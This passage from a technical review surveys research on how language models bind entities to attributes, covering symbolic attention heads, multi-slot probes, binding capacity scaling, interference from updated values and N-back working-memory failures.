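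The model learned addition first, within about 5,000 steps. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, the "=" began to attend to variables in the sum, layer 2 began to match names precisely, and accuracy on sums with variables jumped. The model still failed when b was the second term, a case that never appeared in training, because layer 1 attended too weakly to b in that position. This problem disappeared between steps 14,500 and 16,000. In a second run, the late problem occurred when k was the first term, so which variable causes trouble depends partly on chance.

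Exoo and colleagues also proved a theorem about how the lookup could arise. In a simplified model where addition and the copying in layer 1 already work, the first training step on sums with one variable changes the matching matrix of layer 2 mainly by a multiple of

$$\sum_{v} u_v\,(u_v + p)^{\top}$$

Here $u_v$ is the copied name of variable $v$, and $p$ encodes the position of "=". Suppose these vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, and the "=" holds $u_f + p$. A number with the name f then scores 2, while a number with the name c scores 1. So a single step is enough to start matching every variable with itself.

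The proof assumes that each text contains only one assignment, so the model could find the right number without any binding. It also assumes far more numbers and tokens than variables, whereas the trained model had 12 variables and only 16 tokens per text. The sum has one term for each variable, so a name that never occurred in training would have no term. The experiments don't test new names either. Both studies used a fixed set of names, and a model could learn to match each one separately.

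### Symbol abstraction heads

A rule about arbitrary words is a better test of whether a network has learned something general. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B prompts like "cup sky cup, pen fog pen, oak jar", which the model should continue with "oak". If the examples were "cup sky sky, pen fog fog", the right answer would be "jar". The words are random, so associations between them don't help. The model was right 95 percent of the time, and the researchers traced its answers to three groups of attention heads:

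- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, identify the role of the third word in each example. They attend from that word to the earlier identical one and copy its place in the example (first or second) rather than the word itself.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the roles in the examples to predict the role of the missing word.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word with that role in the last, incomplete example and copy it.

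To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues compared examples such as "cup sky cup" and "sky cup cup". Both end in the same word, but it repeats the first word in one example and the second word in the other. Copying a head's output from one prompt to the other therefore changes the role without changing the word at that position. Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The researchers had to disable almost all of the least important heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

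The roles are not completely abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups also contained traces of the particular words. The symbolic induction heads were mostly the same heads that produce function vectors, the compact task encodings that Yin and Steinhardt studied. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel traced the same three stages in three families of models and found that the stages worked well before the models became accurate.

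### Data or architecture?

Li and Webb asked whether such mechanisms come from the training data or from the transformer's design. They trained networks from scratch on a shorter version of the word task, with one complete and one incomplete example. A transformer with GPT-2 Small's design developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two groups of heads.

Their main measure is a mean intervention at the third word of the example, which replaces the average vector for one rule with that for the other. The flip rate is how often the model then gives the answer that the other rule requires. They varied the training data in four ways:

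| What varied | Least varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | near 100% |
| Number of rules | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens restricted to one role | All | near 0% | None | 98% |

More varied data raised the flip rate every time. But with only 200 examples, the model never learned to solve new problems, so that result is weak evidence of which method it used. The ten rules were also longer than the original two, so the number of rules was not the only difference.

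The flip rates also depend on the stage of training and the size of the model. Li and Webb measured them when the model first reached 95 percent accuracy. With a vocabulary of 50 or 100 tokens, training well past that point raised the flip rate sharply. With a vocabulary of 50, the 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0 percent when it first reached that accuracy, while a two-layer transformer had a flip rate of 96 percent. Both trained on the same kind of data, so data diversity cannot explain this difference.

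To test binding, they used five-token inputs made of two pairs followed by one of the entities. Given "Ann pie Pete jam Pete", for example, the model should answer "jam". At the final token, they swapped the two average vectors that they treat as binding IDs. In this example, the answer flips if the model says "pie" instead. They estimated the averages on half of the entities and tested them on the other half.

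| Network | Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Any token can be an entity or an attribute | 100% |
| Transformer | Each token always keeps one role | 44% |
| Transformer | Vocabulary of five tokens | 23% |
| MLP without attention | Varied | 100% |

The result for five tokens is low because there are at most 800 different inputs, few enough for a large network to memorise. The 44 percent is harder to apply to real language, where most words keep one role. "Alice", for example, is almost always a name, yet swapping labels worked in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model that Feng and Steinhardt tested. Other kinds of variety in ordinary text must be able to compensate for these fixed roles.

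The network without attention concatenates all the token vectors and passes the result through a stack of MLP layers. It also had a flip rate of 100 percent, so Li and Webb conclude that symbolic mechanisms arise mainly from data diversity, not architecture.

The experiment shows that a network without attention can solve this task and pass this test, but the task suits such a network unusually well. The attributes are always the second and fourth tokens, so the network doesn't have to search for them. It can compare the last token with the first and third, then output the second or fourth. In real text, "Thailand" could be token 17 or token 1,700. A network with separate weights for each position would have to learn to handle each arrangement, and this one can't take in more than 16 tokens.

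A network can also pass the flip test without ever giving Pete and jam a common label, as long as it has a signal at the end of the input that means "answer from the second pair". In the word task, the researchers changed only one token's vector in the transformer, but in the MLP they had to add the change to the single vector that holds the whole input.

Even on the word task, the transformer learned faster, reaching its full accuracy after about 20,000 steps, while the MLP took about 40,000. The transformer also had over five times as many weights, so attention may not be the reason. Li and Webb call this a modest advantage in efficiency, but such a delay could matter more in a language model, which has a limited training budget and much else to learn.

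They also removed features from the transformer one at a time. One version had separate MLP weights for each position, another used the same matrix for queries, keys and values, and a third replaced the dot product in attention with a small network. The first two had flip rates of 100 percent, and the third had a rate of about 90 percent. No single one of these features is necessary, but each version kept most of the others. The version with separate MLP weights, for example, still used the same attention weights at every position.

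Theory also gives a reason to expect architecture to matter. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that a trained MLP cannot learn certain rules about same and different symbols well enough to apply them to symbols it has never seen, whereas transformers can. Suitable weights for the MLP exist, but training doesn't find them. Suppose the MLP has separate input weights for each symbol in each position, and "cup" and "pen" never occur in training. Nothing in training then distinguishes "cup" from "pen" in the second position, so on average the MLP responds to "cup cup" exactly as it does to "cup pen".

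The theorem does not contradict Li and Webb's results because, as *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) points out, it applies to networks that receive each symbol as a separate input. Li and Webb's MLP looks up the same vector for "cup" in every position, which gives it a way to detect a repeated word. Their networks had also seen the vocabulary during training.

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the role of data because it compares versions of the same 12-layer transformer trained on different material. Each text lists coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, then assigns an item to each shape and asks which item goes with red. After training on lists of up to eight shapes, the model had perfect accuracy on lists of that length but averaged only 37 percent on longer ones. Patching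 showed that it retrieved answers almost entirely by order.

Buzeta and colleagues then continued training with pictures instead of the written descriptions, and later with a mixture of the two. Accuracy on long written lists rose to 70 percent, and the model retrieved answers mainly by name. They suggest that pictures make order useless, since a red circle can be anywhere in the image. Pictures also take up more tokens, so they trained another version on text with filler between the pairs. That version reached 58 percent and still relied mostly on order, so length explains only part of the gain. A network that binds by order could pass Li and Webb's flip test and still fail on longer lists.

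In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained seven architectures on the same data. Each text contained 32 pairs of a key and a value, followed by one of the keys, and the network had to produce its value. The best transformers gave the right value a probability of 100 percent. Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text, reached 90 percent, while Hyena reached 30 percent and H3 less than 2 percent. The transformers stored each key at the position of its value, as an induction circuit does, whereas Mamba usually combined the two at the position of the next key. Mamba did this with a small component that mixes neighbouring tokens, and could not learn the task without it.

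With 32 pairs, the architecture determined whether and how a network learned to bind on the same data. But its effect depended on the task. When Arora and colleagues used texts in which a key and its value could be several tokens apart, Mamba learned to bind even without the mixing component and, like the transformers, stored the key at the value.

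## Can one token carry the bindings of two entities?

In nearly all the experiments so far, each attribute belongs to one entity. Even in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, where entities have several attributes, every attribute fills exactly one cell of the grid. In ordinary English, one word can go with more than one entity. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", "food" goes with both Alice and Bob, with a different verb for each.

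Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey turned this into a test in *Slot Machines* (April 2026) by adding a second sentence, "Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." If a model copied each sentence's names and verbs to its object and added them up, "food" and "drinks" would receive the same four vectors, for Alice, Bob, prepares and consumes. The superposition catastrophe, which separate tokens seemed to prevent, would then occur within a single token. Simple binding IDs don't solve this either, because "food" would need both Alice's label and Bob's, plus a record of who does what.

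### A probe with several slots

Bogdan and Lindsey first checked whether one token holds information about several entities. They prepared 10,000 texts, each describing eight characters with four sentences per character. The descriptions imply one of 15 traits without naming it. For example, one character is bad at poker because their face gives everything away, which presumably means they are honest. They ran Qwen3-32B on the texts and saved the vector from layer 45 of 64 at the full stop of each sentence.

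At every full stop, the probe had to predict the trait of each character described so far. At a full stop in the third description, for instance, it made three predictions from the same vector. It consisted of several linear classifiers, the slots, which all characters shared, and one router per character, which decided how much weight each slot got. For character $e$ and token $t$, with activation $h_t$,

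$$\alpha_{e,t} = \text{softmax}(R_e^{\top} h_t), \qquad p_{e,t} = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^{\top} h_t\Big)$$

Here $W_k$ is the classifier for slot $k$, which scores all 15 traits, and $R_e$ is the router. The weights $\alpha$ sum to 1, and $p$ gives the predicted probability of each trait. Training adjusted the classifiers and routers together to make the predictions as accurate as possible, without specifying what each slot should specialise in.

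| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots | 5 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.8% |

Accuracy is low with one slot because the probe's single classifier makes the same prediction for every character at a given token, so it can't be right about two characters with different traits. Of the 144 predictions for each text, 32 concern the character described in the current sentence and 28 concern the previous character. A probe that always got the current character right and guessed the rest would score about 27 percent. If it also got the previous character right, it would score about 46 percent. These scores are close to the actual accuracies with one and two slots.

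The routers confirm this reading. In Qwen3-32B, one slot (the current-entity slot) specialised in the character under description, and another (the prior-entity slot) in the character just before. Accuracy was nearly perfect for the current character, high for the previous one, and lower for characters further back. The exception was the first character, whose trait remained readable deep into the text. Separate probes for every combination of token and character showed much the same pattern, so the routers did not create it.

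The two slots read from almost unrelated directions (the correlation between their weights was 0.11), which keeps the two characters apart. As a toy example, let "tall" be (1, 0) and "funny" be (0, 1), and give each slot two numbers of its own. In "Alice is tall. Bob is funny.", the vector at the final full stop is (0, 1, 1, 0), with Bob's trait first and Alice's second. With the traits swapped, it is (1, 0, 0, 1). If both characters shared the same two numbers, the traits would add up to (1, 1) in both cases.

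Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, had already suggested that attention could write to slots like this. In their simplest version, a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one:

$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

The matrix $A$ moves the copied information into different directions, and in Qwen3-32B it also seems to change how similar traits are to each other. If $A$ only rotated the information, two traits with similar vectors in one slot would have equally similar vectors in the other. The similarities in the two slots would then have a correlation of 1, but Bogdan and Lindsey measured 0.34 across all pairs of traits.

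The same two slots appeared in conversations where a user and an assistant took turns describing characters. On the assistant's turn, the prior-entity slot held the user's character, and on the user's next turn it held the assistant's. So the slots depend on order, and neither is tied to one speaker.

### Which slot does the model use?

To test whether the model uses these copies, Bogdan and Lindsey ran four experiments of 200 trials each on short lists of characters. Suppose Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny and David is brave, in that order. Information about Alice is in the current-entity slot at her own tokens and in the prior-entity slot at Bob's.

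| Question | Changing the current-entity slot | Changing the prior-entity slot |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large effect | Clear effect |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | No clear evidence | Clear effect, through the MLPs |
| Is anyone tall? | Clear effect | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | Clear effect | None |

For the first question, the researchers made a second list in which Alice and Carol had traded places, so that David came after Alice. They patched the tokens of the sentences about Bob and David from that list into the original. These sentences have the same words in both lists but follow different characters. The patch raised the score of "David" and lowered that of "Bob". Patching the keys worked better than patching the values, as one would expect if attention selects a token that carries "the previous character is Alice", the way an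 induction head does with single words.

Patching wouldn't work for opposite traits, because the vector at "cool" might already contain the conclusion that there is a conflict, and the patch would copy that too. The researchers instead estimated a direction for each trait of the previous character, by averaging the vectors at trait words whose predecessor had that trait. At Bob's "cool", they added

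$$\Delta = \lambda\,\big(v^{\text{prior}}(\text{uncool}) - v^{\text{prior}}(\text{tall})\big)$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. This should make the vector indicate that Alice is uncool and leave Bob's trait alone. When they added it to the input of the MLPs, the model became more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Adding it to the keys and values did not have this effect. So the MLPs at Bob's token seem to compare the two slots there. The comparable edit at Alice's own token pushed the model towards "yes" in both directions, which probably means that it merely disrupted the model. Unlike in the other experiments, the question came before the list, so the model could look for conflicts as it read.

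The other two questions produced a different result. To test whether the model would report that someone is tall, the researchers used one list in which Alice is tall and one in which she is funny. Patching Alice's tokens from the first list into the second made the model more likely to do so. Patching Bob's tokens had almost no effect, although they should carry the information that the previous character is tall. For the last question, the researchers swapped Alice's and Carol's traits and asked for the tall character's name. Patching the tokens about Alice and Carol changed the model's answer, while patching those about Bob and David did not.

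Three of these experiments replaced everything at a character's tokens, so they can't distinguish a slot from other information stored in the same place. This weakens the positive result for "Who came after Alice?", since the patched tokens might carry the order of the characters in some other form. In addition, the probe decoded traits, whereas this question depends on names. Replacing everything strengthens the negative results, because the patch moved any usable copy of Alice's trait at Bob's tokens, whatever its form. However, the model could still attend to Alice's own tokens, which conflicted with the patched ones, and it might use the copy if it couldn't attend to the original.

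### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe may decode information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses, as Barez and colleagues point out. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined this with a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many separate features. The study ranked these features both by how much a probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Many features the probe relied on had little effect on the model's answer, though some were important for both.

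Slots are one possible reason why changing a direction that a probe reads might not change the model's answer. In Wattenberg and Viégas's formula, a trait has one direction when it belongs to the current token and another when attention has copied it from the previous one. They call such duplicates echo features. If the model computes the answer from the original, a probe may still predict the answer very well from the echo, but changing the echo will have no effect.

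The model uses the prior-entity slot to compare neighbouring entities, and apparently to find which entity came next, but not to report whether an entity is tall. Whether a model uses a piece of information therefore depends on the question it is answering. A patching experiment with one kind of question can't show whether the model uses that information for other kinds.

### Two people, one object

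If the model can't answer simple questions from the prior-entity slot, it may struggle when a sentence ties two people to one word. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 100 pairs of sentences like the one about food and drinks and asked four questions about each. They started the model's reply for it, with words such as "Alice is the one who prepares", so that the next word would be the answer. They left out replies that named neither object, so guessing would score 50 percent.

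Two controls kept the facts the same but changed the wording. In the separated version, each fact has its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). In the flipped version, the object comes first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), so a model can store "food, prepared" at "Alice" and "food, consumed" at "Bob", with one binding at each token. Most models were nearly perfect on the separated version and did much better on the flipped version than on the original.

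In the original version, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance. Larger models, including Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7, also regularly made mistakes, as did GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

Accuracy of up to 75 percent is not evidence that a model has stored two bindings at one token. The table shows the expected accuracy of two models that use simpler methods. One stores only the person and verb nearest to each object, and guesses when it has no record. The other links each object to the nearest person and ignores the verb.

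| Question | Right answer | Nearest person and verb | Nearest person only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Alice prepare? | Food | 50% | 0% |
| What does Bob prepare? | Drinks | 50% | 0% |
| What does Alice consume? | Drinks | 100% | 100% |
| What does Bob consume? | Food | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 75% | 50% |

An average near 50 percent could therefore come from guessing or from a consistent mistake. Accuracy differed between the four questions, and one was consistently harder, so the models were probably not just guessing.

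The controls show that the models can handle the facts themselves. They don't quite prove that the limit is the number of bindings per token, because the original wording is probably also rarer in ordinary text than either control, and some models may fail because they parse it badly. Testing an equally unusual sentence that ties each object to only one person would help to tell these explanations apart.

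### Newer models

The best models in this test are now about a year old. Simon Willison dates Claude Opus 4.5 to November 2025. Changes to Anthropic's public interface make the test harder to repeat on later Claude models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 rejects requests that supply the start of the model's reply. One could ask for a one-word answer instead, but newer models may reason before answering. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that users can't turn this reasoning off in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1.

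Letting the model reason before it answers would defeat the purpose of the test. A model that first writes "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." has turned the original version into the separated one, which even weak models can handle. Newer models are better at answering multi-step questions without reasoning first, so they would probably pass the original test too, but passing would not show how they do it.

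### How could a model succeed?

Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities. A model might store a vector for each conjunction of a person and a verb, it might use slots, or it might put one of the bindings on a neighbouring token, such as the full stop after "food". With a tensor product for each conjunction, the first possibility is

$$\text{food} = \text{prepares} \otimes \text{Alice} + \text{consumes} \otimes \text{Bob}$$

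and with a matrix for each slot, the second is

$$\text{food} = A_1(\text{prepares} + \text{Alice}) + A_2(\text{consumes} + \text{Bob})$$

Slots and conjunctions both give "food" and "drinks" different vectors, but conjunctions are easier to search. Suppose all the vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, and the model must find what Alice prepares. A search for prepares ⊗ Alice scores 1 at "food" and 0 at "drinks". With slots, a search for "prepares" and "Alice" in both slots scores 2 at "food" and at "drinks", although the two words share a slot only at "food". The model would have to search each slot separately and ignore partial matches. That may be why a model can hold two entities in slots without being able to retrieve an arbitrary fact about either.

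A separate code for every conjunction would take far too many codes, as *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) also argues. A model can avoid this by building conjunctions with a general rule, such as a tensor product.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) studied the vector at the full stop in seven language models. They fitted a formula based on tensor products to these vectors, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding sentence from them. Some sentences had two clauses, each with its own subject, verb and object. When the researchers used the formula to replace one noun in the vector, the network usually reconstructed the sentence with the new noun. This is some evidence that a single token can carry the structure of two clauses in readable form.

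They also fitted the formula without certain word-position pairs, then tested it on sentences containing those pairs. If a model used an unrelated vector for each pair, the formula could do no better than assign the words from $n$ withheld pairs to their positions at random, which would be right $1/n!$ of the time, or one time in six for three pairs. The formula did substantially better than that in all seven models. This is evidence against a separate code for every pair, but not against slots, because the formula allows any linear transformation of the tensor product. For a fixed position, such a transformation amounts to multiplying the word's vector by a matrix, as in the slot equation.

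The researchers had trained the network that read the full stops, so its success doesn't show that the language models use the information stored there. They therefore also replaced GPT-OSS-20b's own activations at the input tokens. The model's accuracy on six tasks, including short programs with variables, fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. Editing parts of the structure produced the intended answer 90 percent of the time on average.

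These edits also bear on the idea that bindings spread over neighbouring tokens, because they show that GPT-OSS spreads the structure of a sentence over more tokens than the identity of its words. Editing a word's own token was usually enough to change the word. But to change its role, for example to move "polite" from the tourists to the economists, the researchers had to edit other tokens too, or accuracy dropped substantially.

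The full stop is a plausible place for a second binding. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) tried to reconstruct the preceding text from single tokens in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Punctuation and words such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst. But models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), GPT-2 still performed well when the researchers erased almost everything in its later layers except the full stops and question marks, and performed badly when they erased only those. Gemma had no layer where punctuation was both sufficient and necessary for good performance.

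A fourth possibility is that the model works out the pairing only when asked. Tang and colleagues found that models gather the relevant clauses at the last token once they have the question. For "What does Alice prepare?", the model could find the "prepares" that follows "Alice", identify its sentence as the first, and retrieve that sentence's object. "Food" would then need only one label, "first sentence", and the test would not require two bindings on one token. This route takes an extra lookup, which fits the stronger models' success.

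Interventions could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Conjunctions | Replacing Alice with Carol should change the vector at "food" differently for "prepares" and "consumes" |
| Slots | The same replacement should change the vector in the same way for any verb, as long as the slot is the same |
| Neighbouring tokens | Patching only the full stop should change the answer about one person and not the other |
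| Worked out when asked | Patching the earlier names and verbs should change the answer even if "food" and the full stop stay fixed |

All of these experiments require access to the model's activations, which outsiders don't have for Claude or Gemini. They could be run on an open-weight model that passed the sentence test. For closed models, longer sentences could help narrow down the possible explanations. If a model has only two slots, it should start to fail at "Alice buys, Bob prepares and Carol consumes food", whereas a model that builds conjunctions by a general rule should handle a third person about as well as the second.

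## When binding fails: many pairs, interference and shared features

Most language models can keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity when a text describes only two entities. They make more mistakes when a text lists many entity-attribute pairs or when an entity's attribute keeps changing. Models that also read images often make mistakes when several objects share a colour or a shape.

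### How many pairs a model can hold

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how recall falls as a text lists more pairs. The task is like the one in *Legible Failures*, where each entity has one obligation and random guessing is right 4 percent of the time, but the number of pairs, $K$, and the amount of filler vary.

If $p(K)$ is the recall with $K$ pairs and $b$ is the chance level, the performance that a model retains is

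$$r(K) = \frac{p(K) - b}{p(1) - b}$$

which is 1 for a single pair and 0 at chance. The half-recall point, $K_{50}$, is the number of pairs at which a smooth curve fitted to $r(K)$ crosses one half. For a model that recalls a single pair 94 percent of the time, this is where recall drops to 49 percent.

A model with a $K_{50}$ of 18 therefore can't handle 18 pairs reliably. The fitted curves have the form

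$$r(K) = \frac{1}{1 + (K/K_{50})^{\beta}}$$

with a steepness $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1.8. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a $K_{50}$ of 18 retains 90 percent of its performance only up to two pairs. Tasks that need several pairs at once are harder still. If a model recalls each of ten pairs 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 60 percent of the time.

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured full curves for 12 models with up to 3 billion weights. One model was still above half at 64 pairs, the longest list. For the other eleven, the half-recall point grew with the number of weights $N$ as

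$$K_{50} = c\,N^{0.82}$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.73, so doubling a model's size multiplies its capacity by about 1.8. The eleven models come from only four families, and the researchers found the law after they had seen the data. They regard it as provisional until someone repeats the test with a prediction fixed in advance.

They also ran a coarser test on 30 models with up to 12 billion parameters. They tried a few fixed list lengths, up to 24 pairs, and recorded the shortest at which recall fell below the halfway level.

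| Family | Number of weights | Pairs at which recall fell below halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3, 10, 24 (the maximum), 16 |

The Pythia models gained almost nothing from a 29-fold increase in size. The fitted law covers only models up to 3 billion weights, and Pythia's capacity did rise in that range, from 3 to 6, so this result doesn't directly contradict the law.

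The median was 3 for 17 models with pre-2023 training recipes and 16 for 12 newer models. The groups overlap. The older OPT-6.7B reached the maximum of 24, while the newer OLMoE reached only 6. The recipes differ in data and architecture, among other things, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference helped. When the researchers analyzed the full curves and accounted for model size, they detected no effect of recipe, but only three of the eleven models in that analysis were new.

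The two tests can also give different results for the same model. OPT-1.3B reached its halfway level at about 10 pairs in the coarse test and 38 on the fitted curve. Comparisons within one test are therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers.

### Filler, position and training time

Filler text greatly lowers recall. With eight pairs and no filler, recall in eight models ranged from 27 to 96 percent. After 256 tokens of filler, it ranged from 10 to 31 percent, close to the 12.5 percent expected from guessing among the eight listed obligations.

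Filler makes even a single pair harder to recall. Across the 12 models, recall of one pair fell by a median of 14 percentage points, and by 54 points in Pythia-410M. Filler roughly halves $K_{50}$ when it is measured against recall without filler, but the median $K_{50}$ hardly changes when it is measured against each model's recall of one pair with the same filler. Filler may therefore make every lookup less reliable without reducing the number of pairs a model can keep apart.

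Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried to predict which queries a model would get wrong. In all seven models they tested, an entity's place in the list predicted errors better than the overlap between the vectors for different entities, and adding the overlap barely improved the prediction. This fits the finding that the order signal becomes diffuse in longer lists. However, recall was best for the earliest pairs and did not recover at the end of the list as it did for Gur-Arieh and colleagues, possibly because of the filler before the question.

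Small transformers trained from scratch on the task take much longer to learn longer lists. In two separate implementations, the median number of training steps $t$ before a network first learned to recall $K$ pairs was

$$t \approx 766\,K^{2.58} \qquad \text{and} \qquad t \approx 667\,K^{2.12}$$

so doubling the number of pairs takes four to six times as many steps. These medians leave out every run that failed to learn in the time allowed. The second exponent is also fragile: it falls to 1.7 without the eight-pair condition, which had only two successful runs.

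A network with 5 million weights learned to hold about 3.7 pairs in this way, while the fitted law, extrapolated to that size, predicts 0.14 pairs. The researchers warn against treating this as a 26-fold gain, because the two measures differ and a capacity below one pair is meaningless. Still, a tiny transformer can evidently hold several pairs if it is trained on exactly this task, so the architecture alone does not explain the low capacity of some pretrained models.

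### When old values get in the way

Suppose a hospital log records one patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125. Each value is correctly bound to the same label, but only the last is current. Psychologists use "proactive interference" to mean older information disrupting the recall of newer information, and "retroactive interference" to mean the reverse.

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested proactive interference with a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each key got between 3 and 400 values in turn, with the updates to different keys shuffled together. At the end, the model had to give the latest value of every key. If "visual art" went from "Braque" to "Pollock" to "Basquiat" to "seascape", the right answer would be "seascape".

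Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Medium-sized and large models were perfect at three updates per key. At 400 updates per key, all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero accuracy, while the large ones still did fairly well. Model size predicted resistance to interference, but the length of text a model can accept did not. Telling models to forget or ignore the earlier values barely helped.

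More updates also make the text longer. To separate the effect of updates from the effect of length, Wang and Sun kept the stream at a fixed length and varied how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect with two keys and below 5 percent with all 46. Input length alone can't explain that drop, but interference may not be the only cause either, because reporting 46 values requires a longer answer than reporting two.

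The order of the updates also mattered. When the updates came in a strict sequence instead of shuffled, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then collapsed.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used the same kind of stream to compare both directions of interference. They gave 39 models identical texts and asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. With three values per key, average accuracy was about 94 percent for both questions. With 300, accuracy fell to 25 percent for the first value and 3 percent for the latest.

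All 39 models scored higher on first values over the whole range of lengths. In comparable experiments with people, new information usually disrupts old information more than the reverse. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention favours early tokens because every later token can attend to them, but they didn't test this by examining any model's internals.

Their overall score, whose maximum is about 188, varied a lot between models:

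| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1b | 126.1 | 1.0 |

Some of the figures for single models look unreliable. GPT-5 reportedly had only 38 percent accuracy on first values at 300 updates, which should limit its score to about 182, interpolating between the tested lengths. Llama-3.2-3b supposedly went from 0 percent at three values to 76 percent at 300. The general pattern is more credible because it is based on many models.

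The two studies' findings on model size conflict. Chattaraj and Raj found that size predicts recall of first values but not of latest ones. However, they had to estimate the sizes of the closed models, and errors in those estimates could easily hide a relationship between size and recall of latest values.

### Swaps or inventions?

A model that gives the wrong value might be confusing two things in the text or making something up. Chattaraj and Raj sorted about 15,000 errors by type:

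| Type of error | Asked for first value | Asked for latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same key | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value of a different key | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that is not in the text | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Nearly right | 1.8% | 0.7% |

When a model gave a wrong value, it was nearly always one that the text had assigned to the same key at another point. Even with 46 keys, the models almost never gave "landform" a value that belonged to "visual art". They kept the keys apart but lost track of which value was current. This is a failure to update a binding, as in the boxes tasks, rather than a swap between entities, such as putting Alice in Bangkok.

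Wang and Sun found a different pattern under heavy load. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one, but they came from further back as the number of updates grew. When accuracy collapsed, the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared, along with some of the first few values for the key. The reason for the disagreement isn't clear, but one possibility is that Chattaraj and Raj pooled errors from all lengths and from a different set of models, which could hide a change at the highest loads.

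### Finding the right item and still answering wrongly

The N-back task provides evidence, missing from both of these studies, about what goes wrong inside the model. The model reads a list of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter $N$ places earlier, so it has to bind each letter to its place in the list. The hardest cases are lures, where the same letter occurred recently but at the wrong distance.

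Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (later retitled *In-context superposition*) that pretrained models perform worse as $N$ grows and that their errors are biased towards recent items, as people's are. A two-layer transformer trained on the task solves it perfectly. Xiong and colleagues argue that pretrained models mix several items together in one representation and must suppress the irrelevant ones to answer. Suppressing the directions that encode the letters' identity improved performance.

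Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, asked whether attention goes to the wrong letter or whether the model finds the right letter and then misuses it. Gong tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. With $N$ = 2, the models wrongly reported a match for 79 percent of lures one place away from the target, compared with 4 percent of other non-matching letters.

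When the models missed a real match, the most important attention heads still attended to the target in all but 7 to 16 percent of cases. In about half of the misses, the heads attended to the target but their output already favored the wrong answer. In most of the others, their output favored the right answer, but later layers did not preserve it.

With lures, the heads usually attended to the wrong letter, because it matched. But the model also had the information it needed to reject the lure. With $N = 2$, a linear probe separated matches from lures almost perfectly, while the model's answers barely separated them.

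Gong then tested several interventions and measured performance by $d'$, the distance between the model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread. A $d'$ of 0 means performance is at chance.

| Intervention | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three main heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half the letter information from all earlier items except the target | +0.60 |
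| Remove a random subspace of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the letter information from the target | −1.54 |
| Disable the ten main heads | −0.93 |

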